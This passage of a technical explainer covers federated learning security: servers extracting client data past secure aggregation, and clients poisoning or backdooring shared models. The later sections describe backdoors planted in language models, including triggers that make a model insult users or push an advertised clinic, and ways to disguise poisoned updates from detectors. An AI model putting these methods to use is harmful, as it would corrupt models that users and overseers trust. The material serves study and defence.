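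With 128 groups, the researchers recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photos almost perfectly. They also built a version of the attack that targets a single record and enlarges a standard image network by only about 1%. From an update averaged over 16,384 photos, it recovered one photo of a minibus exactly, including a number plate that the researchers blanked out before publishing. The server can tune this version to recover, on average, one record from every four batches, whatever their size. To do so, the server needs only a rough idea of how brightness, or some other simple quantity, varies across the clients' data.

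The attacker doesn't have to run the federated learning system. Fowl and colleagues consider a company that submits its own model to somebody else's platform, where the software on the phones works as intended. The attacker can recover a user's photo, but secure aggregation still hides whose it is unless the photo itself identifies its owner.

Around the same time, Boenisch and colleagues proposed "trap weights", which make an existing layer's neurons respond only rarely. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method recovers a smaller share of the data as the total number of images grows, even if the layer grows in proportion.

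The LOKI attack combines a layer whose updates reveal training images with a different model for each client. The customised parameters steer each client's data into a separate part of the update, and the parts stay separate when the server adds the updates up. With 100 clients holding 64 images each, the attack recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, in a single round with several steps of local training. Across three image collections, it recovered between 76% and 86% of the images, compared with less than 1% for earlier attacks. It also shows which client each image came from. The attack leaves a trace because the model has to grow with the number of clients.

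### Cohorts of fake clients

The server usually decides who takes part in a round. If it admits one real client and fills the other places with clients it controls, it can subtract their updates from the sum, leaving the real client's update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, calls this a Sybil attack and adds that a server could also favour real devices it has already compromised.

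*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how this attack also defeats noise when each client adds only a share of it. In the earlier example, 10,000 clients each added noise with a standard deviation of 0.106, so that the noise in the sum had the required standard deviation of 10.6. If 9,999 of those clients are fake and add no noise, the real client's update is protected only by its own share, which has a hundredth of the intended standard deviation. In the easiest case, the fake clients send zeros, so the sum is the target's update with only that small share of noise.

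This attack works against shuffling services as well as masks. These services mix up clients' messages to hide who sent them, but the server can still link a message to its sender if it recognises all the others.

### What clients can check

Clients can block the crudest attack by refusing to continue when their update is all zeros. If enough of them leave, the round fails and the target's masks stay in place. This check doesn't catch the two-parameter attack, because zeros are common in honest updates, especially late in training.

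Comparing models is a better defence. Each client hashes the model it received, producing a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed. It signs the fingerprint and sends it to the others through the server, and all clients stop if any two fingerprints differ. With 32-byte fingerprints and 64-byte signatures, a client in a cohort of 1,000 would download less than 100 KB. The comparison adds a round of messages, but clients can combine it with the key exchange if the protocol has one.

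Pasquini and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the extra messages. Each pair of clients computes its mask from the secret seed and the model. If clients 1 and 2 have different models, client 1 might add 45 while client 2 subtracts 71, so their masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless total.

Both methods need the trustworthy directory of keys that SecAgg already relies on. Neither suits systems that combine updates from clients that started at different times, since those clients legitimately have different models. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still recommends checking that all clients have the same model, four years after Pasquini and colleagues published the attack.

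Comparing fingerprints of the models that clients receive would stop LOKI, but not a server that sends everyone the same model designed to expose their data. Inspecting the model for suspicious layers is unreliable because, as Fowl and colleagues note, a server could shuffle the groups, add decoy neurons, or let the layer behave normally until the round chosen for the attack. Clients would be safer if they could compute each new model themselves from a trusted starting model and a verified sum of updates.

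Signed inclusion lists address a different abuse, in which the server gives clients conflicting accounts of who has dropped out. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) adapts this defence to a network where each hospital shares masks with only a few neighbours. The server first commits to a single list of public keys, so that it can't show different keys to different hospitals. Each hospital then sends its neighbours a signed statement that its update is included, and the neighbours return signed acknowledgements. A hospital releases its secret shares only after it has enough valid acknowledgements.

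With 40 simulated clients, these safeguards increased the protocol's traffic by 9% and its total running time by less than 1%. Rajabi and Toorani didn't test them against an attack, and they assume that clients register their keys honestly at the start. The signatures also don't verify which model a client received or whether a real hospital holds the key.

Only identity checks can keep fake clients out, and they are much easier in a consortium of hospitals than among phones. For phones, Kairouz and colleagues suggest that secure hardware in each device could prove to the other devices that the device is running the right software. Each client would then know that the others had added noise, even if the server knew or controlled the others' updates. But this check can't show that the data on a device belongs to a real person, and a server could buy genuine phones that would pass it.

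### A false sum or an altered model

The server can also lie about the result. It might skip some of the work to save money, or add something of its own to the model. The clients then end up with a model they did not train, even if none of their updates leak.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, imagine a cloud provider that secretly works for an advertiser. After the last round, it retrains the finished model on a small set of altered examples. The model then answers most medical questions as before, but recommends a particular clinic when the question contains a certain phrase. The hard part is doing this without making the other answers worse. In a test with four clients and Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the outcome depended on where the examples came from:

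| Source of the server's examples | Triggered answers that contained the advert | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | – | 7.69 |
| Written by another language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| Public medical questions | 32% | 5.75 |
| Rebuilt from clients' updates | 95% | 7.41 |
| Clients' real data | 95% | 7.47 |

With examples rebuilt from updates, the advert appeared in nearly all triggered answers across medical, mental health and legal questions. Another language model graded the answers.

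The stealthy version of the attack reads individual clients' updates, which secure aggregation would hide. Without them, the server could still alter the model, but users would be more likely to notice that its answers had become worse. But hiding individual updates may not always be enough, because the attack needs only the typical vocabulary of the clients' data, not exact sentences. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most of the tokens from an average over several clients, so the sum from a small consortium might reveal enough of that vocabulary.

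### Checking the sum with a tag

Verifiable aggregation lets clients detect a false sum. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) describes a comparatively simple scheme with two servers run by organisations that don't collude. The first server adds up the updates, and the second helps check the result. Suppose three clients have the two-entry updates (12, 5), (30, 1) and (7, 4).

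1. Before training, each server sends all the clients half of a secret key. In every round the clients expand the full key into a list of check numbers, one for each entry in the model. In this example the list is (3, 8). Each server knows only half the key, so neither can compute the list.
2. Each client multiplies its entries by the check numbers and adds up the products to get a tag. Client 1's tag is $12 \times 3 + 5 \times 8 = 76$. The other two tags are 98 and 53. The scheme works modulo a prime, here 101.
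3. Each client subtracts from its update a pseudorandom list that the second server can also generate, and sends the difference to the first server. It splits its tag the other way round, so that the second server gets the difference and the first can generate the rest.
4. The servers agree on which clients have reported. Each adds up its parts, and they exchange totals under further masks that only the clients can remove. The first server now holds the masked sum of the updates, and the second holds the masked sum of the tags.
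5. The clients download both and remove the masks. The updates add up to (49, 10). The tags add up to 227, or 25 modulo 101. Each client computes $49 \times 3 + 10 \times 8 = 227$, which is also 25, and accepts the sum.

If the first server had returned (49, 11), the clients would have got 235, or 33 modulo 101, and rejected it. A server that doesn't know the check numbers can only guess, and would almost never guess right with a large prime. The prime must also exceed the range of the entries, or a server could add 101 to an entry without changing the result of the check.

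For updates with 20,000 entries, each client needs 18 milliseconds of computation to prepare its messages and 9.5 milliseconds to check the result. The tag is a single number regardless of model or cohort size, and a client transfers about as much data as it would without protection. The second server does most of the extra work, since it has to generate a full-length list for every client.

The scheme also prevents either server from altering the model's weights. The clients generate the first model from two random seeds, one from each server, or download a public model from a source they trust. They then compute every new model from a sum they have checked. Because of the final masks, neither server sees the finished model.

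All this depends on the two servers staying independent. If they collude, they can read every update. All the clients share the check numbers, so if one client passes them to a server, that server can forge results for everyone. Zhou leaves out this case and clients that submit harmful updates.

Rajabi and Toorani keep the single server and add a notary, which receives only short tags. The change nearly doubled the protocol's traffic with 40 clients, probably because every client has to download the full sum to check it. The notary also learns a little about each update from the tags.

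The notary's check is weaker than Zhou's in two ways, both of which Rajabi and Toorani acknowledge. The notary takes the list of contributors from the server, so nobody notices if the server leaves a hospital out of both the list and the sum. The check numbers are also public before the server announces the sum, so the server can choose a false sum that passes. If the check numbers are 3 and 8, for example, the server can add 8 to the sum's first entry and subtract 3 from the second. The result, (57, 7), still gives $57 \times 3 + 7 \times 8 = 227$.

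### Google's trusted hardware system

Trusted hardware is another defense against a dishonest server. It isolates a program from the machine's operator and attests to outsiders which code is running. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on AMD and Intel processors and that Google now uses to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

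Each phone now encrypts its training data and uploads it once, instead of computing updates. It attaches a policy that names the exact programs allowed to process the data. Before uploading, it checks that the policy and the software that manages the decryption keys are both in a public log. That software also runs in trusted hardware, and it releases keys only to machines running the approved programs. These programs train the model, add noise for differential privacy, and release only the noisy results. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days.

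The system also prevents an operator from rerunning part of the training several times and averaging the results, which would remove much of the noise because each run adds fresh noise to the same result. To prevent this, the key manager records what each program has released. If a program that publishes a model every 10 rounds crashes in round 206, it can restart only from a point after round 200.

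Anyone can read the published program and check how much noise it adds. In Google's older system, phone owners could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but they couldn't verify what the server did. In the new design, the server also can't send phones a doctored model, because phones don't train one. Fake clients are less useful too, because the published program adds all the noise itself, so a real client surrounded by fake ones still gets the full amount.

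While the program runs, operators can load settings and data-processing code that the public cannot see, so auditors must verify that the published program gives the same guarantee whatever the operator loads. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each training round uses, but not what they contain.

### The Gboard comparison

Daly and colleagues measure privacy in zCDP, short for zero-concentrated differential privacy. It describes the same kind of protection as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but makes it easier to add up the privacy loss over many rounds. A procedure $M$ satisfies it with budget $\rho$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one device's data,

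$$
D_\alpha\big(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha \qquad \text{for every } \alpha > 1.
$$

Here $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger privacy. If one device can change a single released result by at most $C$, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives $\rho = C^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

| | Older system | Trusted hardware |
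|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: devices that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Japanese model: time taken | 38 days, including training | About 6 days to collect data, before training |
| English model: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| English model: privacy budget (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

In a live test of the English models, with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often with the new model as with the old one.

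The new budget is a third the size, but this corresponds to only about 1.7 times as much noise in a single release, because the budget is inversely proportional to the square of the noise. By the standard conversion, $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$, with $\delta$ at one in a million, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 6.6 to 3.7. This is a real improvement, though still well above the $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 in the earlier examples.

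The older system reached fewer devices because phones had to be available at the right moment and then finish the training task. Of 35.5 million available phones, 20.5 million never received a task, and another 6.5 million received at least one but never completed any. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so phones rarely fail to finish it.

The privacy gain comes mostly from better scheduling. Google can decide in advance when to use each phone's contribution because all the data is already on its servers. In a separate comparison over 5,000 rounds, the older system used some phones up to eight times, sometimes 561 rounds apart. The new one used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. It therefore needed a little over half as much noise for the same privacy budget.

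### What the exchange gives up

Google's new system would not count as federated learning under the original definition, which requires training data to stay on the device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, the Google Research blog post that announced the system on 2 October 2026, describes it as "shifting computation to the server". In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a different definition, based on whether people control which programs may use their data and how those programs anonymise it.

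Outsiders can now verify much more, but a failure would expose more too. An attacker who breaks the masks in SecAgg gets updates, from which they may or may not be able to reconstruct data, while one who defeats the trusted hardware as it processes uploads could read what people typed. Clients have to trust that AMD and Intel designed and made their processors correctly, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels. Expiring keys also wouldn't protect copied uploads if a flaw in the encryption later let someone read them without the keys.

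I expect the public record of code and noise to deter misuse better than a promise to follow a protocol when a keyboard has millions of users who can't inspect the server.

A small consortium with sensitive records has less to gain, because it can verify its members and keep its raw data in-house.

### Who still runs cryptographic secure aggregation

Google has the clearest public record of using cryptographic secure aggregation at scale. It still uses the technique for statistics, in the Android safety system that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026.

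The situation is less clear for model training. Daly and colleagues write that Google's "old system" used SecAgg and its successor, Willow, with each client adding a share of the noise. They report that the new system is in production for Gboard, but they do not say that Google has switched off the old one everywhere. Meta's Papaya, described in 2022, is a hybrid system in which phones compute the updates and trusted hardware on the server adds them up.

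Hospitals and banks can get secure aggregation from open-source software such as Flower. Rajabi and Toorani showed that Flower can handle a clinical task, but only in a simulation on a single computer with a public research dataset.

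## Why a hidden contribution can poison the model

Clients can be attackers too. Poisoning means sending a false or manipulated update to damage or steer the shared model. Secure aggregation hides a poisoned update from the server as thoroughly as an honest one.

### False data and false updates

In data poisoning, the attacker plants false training examples and lets the client's software train on them as usual. A phone's owner can do this by typing nonsense, without breaking into anything. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the software and can write any numbers into the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why this is more powerful. A function that picks the larger of two numbers always has a gradient of 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a gradient of 50 there, but someone who edits the update can write 50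 directly.

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Others want a backdoor, which changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses. The trigger can be something the attacker adds to the input, such as a pattern of pixels or an odd word, or something that occurs naturally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain billboard advertisement as a stop sign. With a backdoor in the shared model, every car that passes the advertisement would make the mistake, and the attacker would not have to touch the billboards or the cars.

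Honest clients can also send bad updates, for example when a hospital's staff mislabel a batch of scans or its scanner develops a fault. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a detector can't distinguish general sabotage from a system failure. In a consortium of hospitals, faults are probably more common than attacks, and the masks hide both equally well.

### Model replacement

Suppose ten clients train a model in which one weight is 5. Training has almost finished, so nine clients leave the weight where it is. An attacker controls the tenth client and wants the weight to be 8. If the attacker submits 8, the average is only 5.3, and later rounds will soon pull the weight back. Submitting 35 instead brings the total to $9 \times 5 + 35 = 80$ and the average to 8.

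Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement, because an attacker can do the same to every weight at once. If the current model is $G$, the attacker's preferred model is $X$ and the server takes a plain average over $n$ clients, the attacker submits

$$
\tilde{L} = G + n\,(X - G).
$$

Averaging divides the exaggerated change by $n$ and leaves $X$. The formula assumes that the other clients' changes roughly cancel out, which is closest to true late in training, but the attack doesn't need the formula to hold exactly. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ can raise the multiplier a little each time it takes part and check whether the backdoor appears in the next model.

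If the server can read individual updates, a 35 among nine 5s stands out. With secure aggregation, it receives only the sum, 80, which is also what it would receive if all ten clients had honestly submitted 8. The modulus doesn't prevent this, because it has to be large enough for the sum of all the updates, and a single client can submit a value anywhere in that range.

If the server weights clients by how much data they hold, the attacker can lie about that amount instead. Suppose nine hospitals each report 1,000 records and a model weight of 5, while the tenth reports an unremarkable model weight of 8 but claims to have 81,000 records. The weighted average is $(9{,}000 \times 5 + 81{,}000 \times 8)/90{,}000 = 7.7$. If the record counts are masked too, the server sees only their total. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, weights clients equally to prevent this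 kind of exaggeration.

### What the server loses

Poisoning is possible with or without secure aggregation, because the 35 has the same effect on the average whether or not anyone can see it. But secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting each update before using it and from finding out afterwards who sent a bad one.

The server can still test the new model on its own data. If the results are poor, it can discard the round, return to the previous model and try again with other clients. This works against severe general damage. Milder damage is harder to spot, because nobody knows how good the model would otherwise have been. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a provider whose model could have reached 85% accuracy. If an attack holds it to around 80%, the provider may conclude that 80% is the best the task allows. The server may also lack suitable test data, as Zhang,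 Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *SAFELearning*.

Backdoors pass accuracy tests because the test data rarely contains the trigger. One of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors made a model classify green cars as birds. The dataset they used, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 images, of which 30 show green cars. A model that got every green car wrong and everything else right would score 99.95%. *BaFFLe* (2020) widens the search by asking participants for feedback on the new model. This is compatible with secure aggregation, but the participants still need examples on which the model misbehaves.

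Tracing the problem to a particular client is even harder. The server has a list of who took part in each round, so if the participants change between rounds, it could look for a client that was present whenever something went wrong. When the same ten hospitals join every round, attendance can't distinguish them. The server could leave out one hospital at a time and see when the problem disappears, but subtracting one total from another would then roughly reveal each hospital's update.

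### The 2018 experiment

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. For image recognition, they divided CIFAR-10's training photos unevenly among 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker tried to make the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. For word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with 100 in each round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a chosen word after a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

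The attacker mixed backdoor examples with ordinary ones, so that its model learned to tell them apart, and trained slowly to stay close to the shared model. It then multiplied its change to the model by 100 and submitted the result. One attacker in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually. Data poisoning without the multiplication failed in the same setting.

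Attackers who controlled more clients could keep renewing the backdoor. In the image task, 1% of clients did as well with model replacement as 20% did with data poisoning. In the word task, model replacement with 8 of 80,000 clients achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed at least 400 clients for a similar result, or about 2,000 according to another number in the same paper.

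Backdoors planted near the end of training lasted much longer than those planted early, which soon disappeared because honest clients were still making big changes that overwrote them. Backdoors that used common phrases also faded faster than those that used rare ones, probably because honest clients' own text kept correcting the model.

The percentage for the image backdoors comes from a narrow test. The 1,000 test images for each backdoor were rotated and cropped versions of three photos, and no honest client had any images with the backdoor feature. The word-prediction results do not share that weakness, and Zhang and colleagues later showed that a single attacker could plant a backdoor in a model trained with SecAgg itself.

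Bagdasaryan and colleagues also asked whether inspection would have stopped the attack if the server could have read the updates. They gave the attacker a second goal during training, to look normal:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}.
$$

The first term measures errors on the ordinary and backdoor examples, and the second measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector. The attacker chooses $\alpha$ to balance the two. The resulting updates did not stand out, because honest clients with different data send very different updates. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* also lists uneven data as a factor that helps poisoners and weakens defences against them.

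So when the server gives up inspecting individual updates, it may lose less protection against a skilled attacker than it seems. It loses more against clumsy attackers, and more still against accidental faults such as a broken scanner, because nobody is disguising the faulty updates as normal.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that researchers had exaggerated the danger of poisoning. Studies of attacks often assumed an attacker who controlled up to 25% of clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that is 250 million phones. Model poisoning requires breaking into the software on each phone. The attacker must buy devices at about $25 each, rent a botnet or build one, then employ engineers to keep up with changes in the app. A team capable of this would make more money from bank fraud. An insider at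 the app's developer might reach that many phones, but would probably control the server too.

They put realistic limits at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. At those levels, most rounds contain no attacker. In their largest test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01% of clients compromised, it would pick an attacker about 2.5 times on average during all of training.

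Their experiments covered attacks that aim at general damage. With plain averaging and no defence, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shoppers' purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The team describes plain averaging as highly robust on this evidence. That is fair for data poisoning, but a nine-point loss to model poisoning is not negligible. (For a third task, handwriting, the paper gives a loss of about two points in one place and ten in another.) The scoring is also generous, because it uses each run's best accuracy from any round. A model that an attacker ruined near the end is still scored at its earlier peak. A server that keeps old versions could restore the one from that peak, but only if it detected the damage.

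With a simple limit on the size of each update, most losses fell below one percentage point, even with 1% of clients compromised. However, a server that sees only the sum can't enforce this limit by inspecting individual updates. The clients' own software can apply the limit before masking, which works against data poisoning because the software is intact. A model poisoner will skip this step unless the protocol requires proof of compliance.

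The reassurance doesn't extend to backdoors. An attacker who wants to ruin a model has to keep interfering, because honest clients repair the damage between attacks. Someone planting a backdoor may need only one good opportunity, so 2.5 would be enough. A backdoor lasts longer if it targets rare inputs, since few honest clients hold examples that would correct it. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge the difference, citing 2020 work by Wang and colleagues on backdoors for unusual inputs. They note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but has no effect as general sabotage. *FedBlock* (2024) describes a refinement in which the attacker repeatedly pulls its model back towards the shared one during training, so that even the scaled-up update looks less extreme.

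The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles imply. A few compromised phones are unlikely to wreck a keyboard model that limits each update, but they might still teach it to suggest a particular brand.

### When one client is a tenth of the cohort

The argument that attackers are too few to matter fails when the participants are ten hospitals. One compromised hospital is 10% of the cohort, a thousand times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for model poisoning on phones, and it takes part in every round. It can replace the shared model by multiplying its update by only 10, and it can wait until training is nearly over to do so.

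Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is impractical among institutions such as banks and hospitals, which sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. A member that poisoned the model would risk a lawsuit or prosecution, and an outsider would have to break in and keep access for a long time. They also tested data poisoning by a small share of the institutions' customers. It had no effect on plain averaging, whether the false data was spread over all 50 institutions or concentrated in a few.

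The second result makes sense, because a few bad records have little effect among many good ones. The contract argument is weaker when the consortium uses secure aggregation. A contract deters members only if someone can prove which of them broke it, and the masks remove the most direct evidence. An intruder may also need only a single round to plant a backdoor. Most hospitals have no reason to sabotage a model they want to use, but a consortium should recognise when it is relying on their good behaviour. Contracts also don't address faults that nobody has noticed.

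In recent experiments with ten clients, Perifanis and Pavlidis, whose sketch-recognition model appeared earlier, had some clients add a small white pattern to 20% of their training sketches and label them all as doughnuts. The attackers did not scale up their updates. After 50 rounds with one attacker, the model misclassified only 0.7% of marked sketches as doughnuts, barely above the 0.4% without an attack. The rate reached 21.9% with three attackers and 31.3% with five, and both rates were still rising. Accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by at most about half a percentage point, so a routine test would have shown almost no sign of the attack.

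In a second attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as doughnuts. Three attackers, who happened to hold 64% of everyone's circles, succeeded with 12.6% of circles. A different set of five, who held 21%, had no effect. The attack's success depended on the attackers' share of the relevant data. A specialist hospital that holds most of a consortium's cases of a rare disease could therefore teach the model to misdiagnose it without any multiplier, whether through malice or a mistake in its records.

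FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares each update with one it computes on its own clean data, cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.8% with three attackers and 4.0% with five. The server has to read every update to make this comparison.

### Poisoned language models

Consortia can also use federated learning to fine-tune an existing language model, usually by training a small set of added weights. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked three open models of about seven billion parameters. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious. These clients poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by only 1.2. One test was meant to make the model insult the user in response to a trigger such as "Current year: 2024".

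With plain averaging, 44% to 92% of triggered prompts produced the insult on Llama 2, depending on the kind of trigger, compared with 18% to 52% on Qwen2.5 and 7% to 38% on Mistral. Two established defences, FLAME and FreqFed, hardly helped on Llama 2, where the attacks still succeeded 49% to 94% of the time. Both defences look for updates that differ from the rest. On average, FLAME caught 16% of the malicious updates and rejected 50% of the honest ones, while FreqFed caught 23% and rejected 52%. Honest clients often looked like the outliers because they had different data and sent scattered updates, while the attackers shared a goal and sent similar ones.

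FedGraph, Chen and colleagues' defence, looks for groups of clients whose updates are too similar. It caught 95.5% of the malicious updates, rejected 2.3% of the honest ones, and eliminated the insults from Llama 2. According to the paper's summary, attack success rates fall below 10% throughout, but they stayed between 29% and 50% in a test where the trigger was supposed to reverse the model's classification of film reviews. The model made about as many of these errors without the trigger, so the backdoor was mostly gone, but the model classified reviews poorly.

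FedGraph compares every pair of updates, which would be impossible if the updates were masked. Adding noise for differential privacy does not require reading the updates. In the insult test, noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ blocked all five kinds of trigger, but it also turned the model's output into gibberish.

Some attacks in the study were not well hidden. When the attackers tried to make Llama 2 answer dangerous questions, it answered 40% to 47% of them even without the trigger. A server that can't read any updates could still discover this by asking the finished model a few such questions.

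Honest clients can poison a model without knowing it. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied ten honest clients that had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from public collections of chatbot conversations. The backdoor's trigger could be an everyday word like "Firstly". When 10% of the training data was poisoned, with the poisoned examples spread across all the clients, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time on two seven-billion-parameter models. With 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time. Answers to ordinary questions stayed about as accurate as before.

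| Study | Clients with poisoned data | Backdoor success, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, sketches | 1 of 10 | 0.7% |
| | 3 of 10 | 21.9% |
| | 5 of 10 | 31.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, language models | 1 of 10 | Under 1% |
| | 4 of 10 | Over 60% |
| | 10 of 10 | 93–99.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, insults on Llama 2 | Up to 4 of 10 | 44–92% |

In both studies that tested it, a single client with poisoned data had almost no effect when it did not multiply its update. The 2018 attacker succeeded alone because it multiplied its update. Oversized updates are the easiest kind for a server to recognise, but secure aggregation hides their size, so a size limit is the most valuable check to restore in a small consortium.

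Such a limit would not stop the backdoors that Zhao and colleagues describe, because no client in their experiments sends an unusual update. Two of the three defences they tested, Krum and FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed when most did. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, FreqFed failed against four attackers. Those attackers poisoned half of their data and scaled up their updates, which may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

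When most clients have poisoned data, inspecting their updates is of little use because poisoned updates are the norm. The training examples are easier to check, and each client can read its own. *ProtegoFed* (2026) has honest clients clean their data before training, though a malicious client can skip this step. The paper also warns that one client's data may not be enough to recognise the poison, so clients may need to share some information about what they find.

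## Checking contributions without seeing them

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. In the earlier example, nine clients submitted a weight of 5 and an attacker submitted 35. The average is 8, but the median is 5, so using the median would have defeated the attack. Other robust rules include the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours.

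These rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation keeps from the server, and the server can't work out a median from the sum alone.

Researchers have tried three ways around this conflict. Clients can prove that their hidden updates obey a fixed rule, several parties can run a robust rule on data none of them can read, or the server can compare sums over small groups of clients.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

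The most common rule limits the size of each client's update. Suppose no client may move any weight by more than 0.5 in one round. The attacker who submitted 35 was trying to add 30. Under the limit it can add only 0.5, which moves the average of ten clients by 0.05, so raising the weight from 5 to 8 would take 60 rounds. This assumes the nine honest clients don't move the weight back down. If each submitted a decrease of 0.06, their combined 0.54 would outweigh the attacker's 0.5.

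The server can't measure a masked update, so each client has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind friend doubts that a red ball and a green ball differ. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees colours can always tell whether the balls were swapped, while a bluffer guesses correctly half the time. A bluffer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, and even after 20 correct answers the friend doesn't know which ball is red. Digital proofs also rely on random challenges. A client can generate these by hashing the earlier parts of its proof, which lets it send the whole proof in one message.

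Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added such proofs to SecAgg+. Each client first commits to its update, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. For an entry $w$ with mask $r$, it sends

$$
C = g^w h^r, \qquad R = g^r,
$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. Take $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, and work modulo 23. Client 1 has the entry 3 and the mask 2, so it sends $C = 2^3 \times 3^2 = 72 \equiv 3$ and $R = 4$. Client 2 has the entry 5 and the mask 1, so it sends $C = 2^5 \times 3 = 96 \equiv 4$ and $R = 2$.

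The server multiplies the two values of $C$ to get 12. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 12 is a commitment to the sum of the entries under the sum of the masks. The server learns from the usual unmasking step that the masks add up to 3. It divides 12 by $3^3 = 27 \equiv 4$ to get 3, then searches for the exponent $x$ for which $2^x \equiv 3$ modulo 23. The exponent is 8, the sum of the two entries. The server uses the values of $R$ to catch clients that cheat with their masks. Here they multiply to 8, or $2^3$, which matches the total mask of 3. If they didn't match, the server would abandon the round and try again with other clients.

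The client must also show that its committed entry is small. If the rule allows whole numbers from 0 to 7, the client writes the entry in binary, so that 5 becomes 101, and commits to each digit. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits together make up the committed entry. An entry of 30 needs five digits, so a client can't produce a valid three-digit proof for it. Clients first shift their updates so that negative values become positive. RoFL uses the Bulletproofs proof system, which merges the proofs for all the entries into one short proof.

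Many defences limit the length of the whole update instead of each entry, which allows a few large entries if the rest are small. For this, the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than the square of the limit. It still has to prove that each entry is small, because the arithmetic is modular and a large sum can wrap around to a small one. Modulo 101, for example, the squares of the entries in the update (10, 1) add up to 101, which wraps around to 0, so the update would appear to have zero length.

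RoFL's commitments also create a risk for recorded rounds. In the example, $h = 3$ equals $2^8$ modulo 23. Anyone who discovers the exponent 8 can compute $R^8 = 4^8 \equiv 9$, which is $h^r$, and divide client 1's $C$ by it to get $8 = 2^3$, so the entry is 3. The same exponent opens every commitment made with the same $g$ and $h$, whereas an attacker on SecAgg would have to break a separate key for each client in each round. RoFL's prototype uses Curve25519, one of the elliptic curves whose safety came into question in December 2026.

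### What a size limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested size limits on two tasks. In each round, 30 of 3,383 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits in the first task, and 40 of 100 trained a model on CIFAR-10's photos in the second. An attacker controlling one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying that client's update by 30 or 100. Limiting the update's length prevented this, even when the attacker used any of three methods designed to work within such limits.

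Attackers who took part in every round could still succeed if they targeted rare inputs. The model classified half of the European-style sevens as ones after 75 rounds, and half of the pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after 500. Backdoors for common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, stayed below 10% accuracy throughout. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them rare enough for the attack to work far better.

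Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could keep taking part in training when the clients are phones, because the attacker would need to control more than 1% of a very large population to be picked often enough. But a hospital in a consortium takes part in every round, so an intruder who breaks into one hospital can too.

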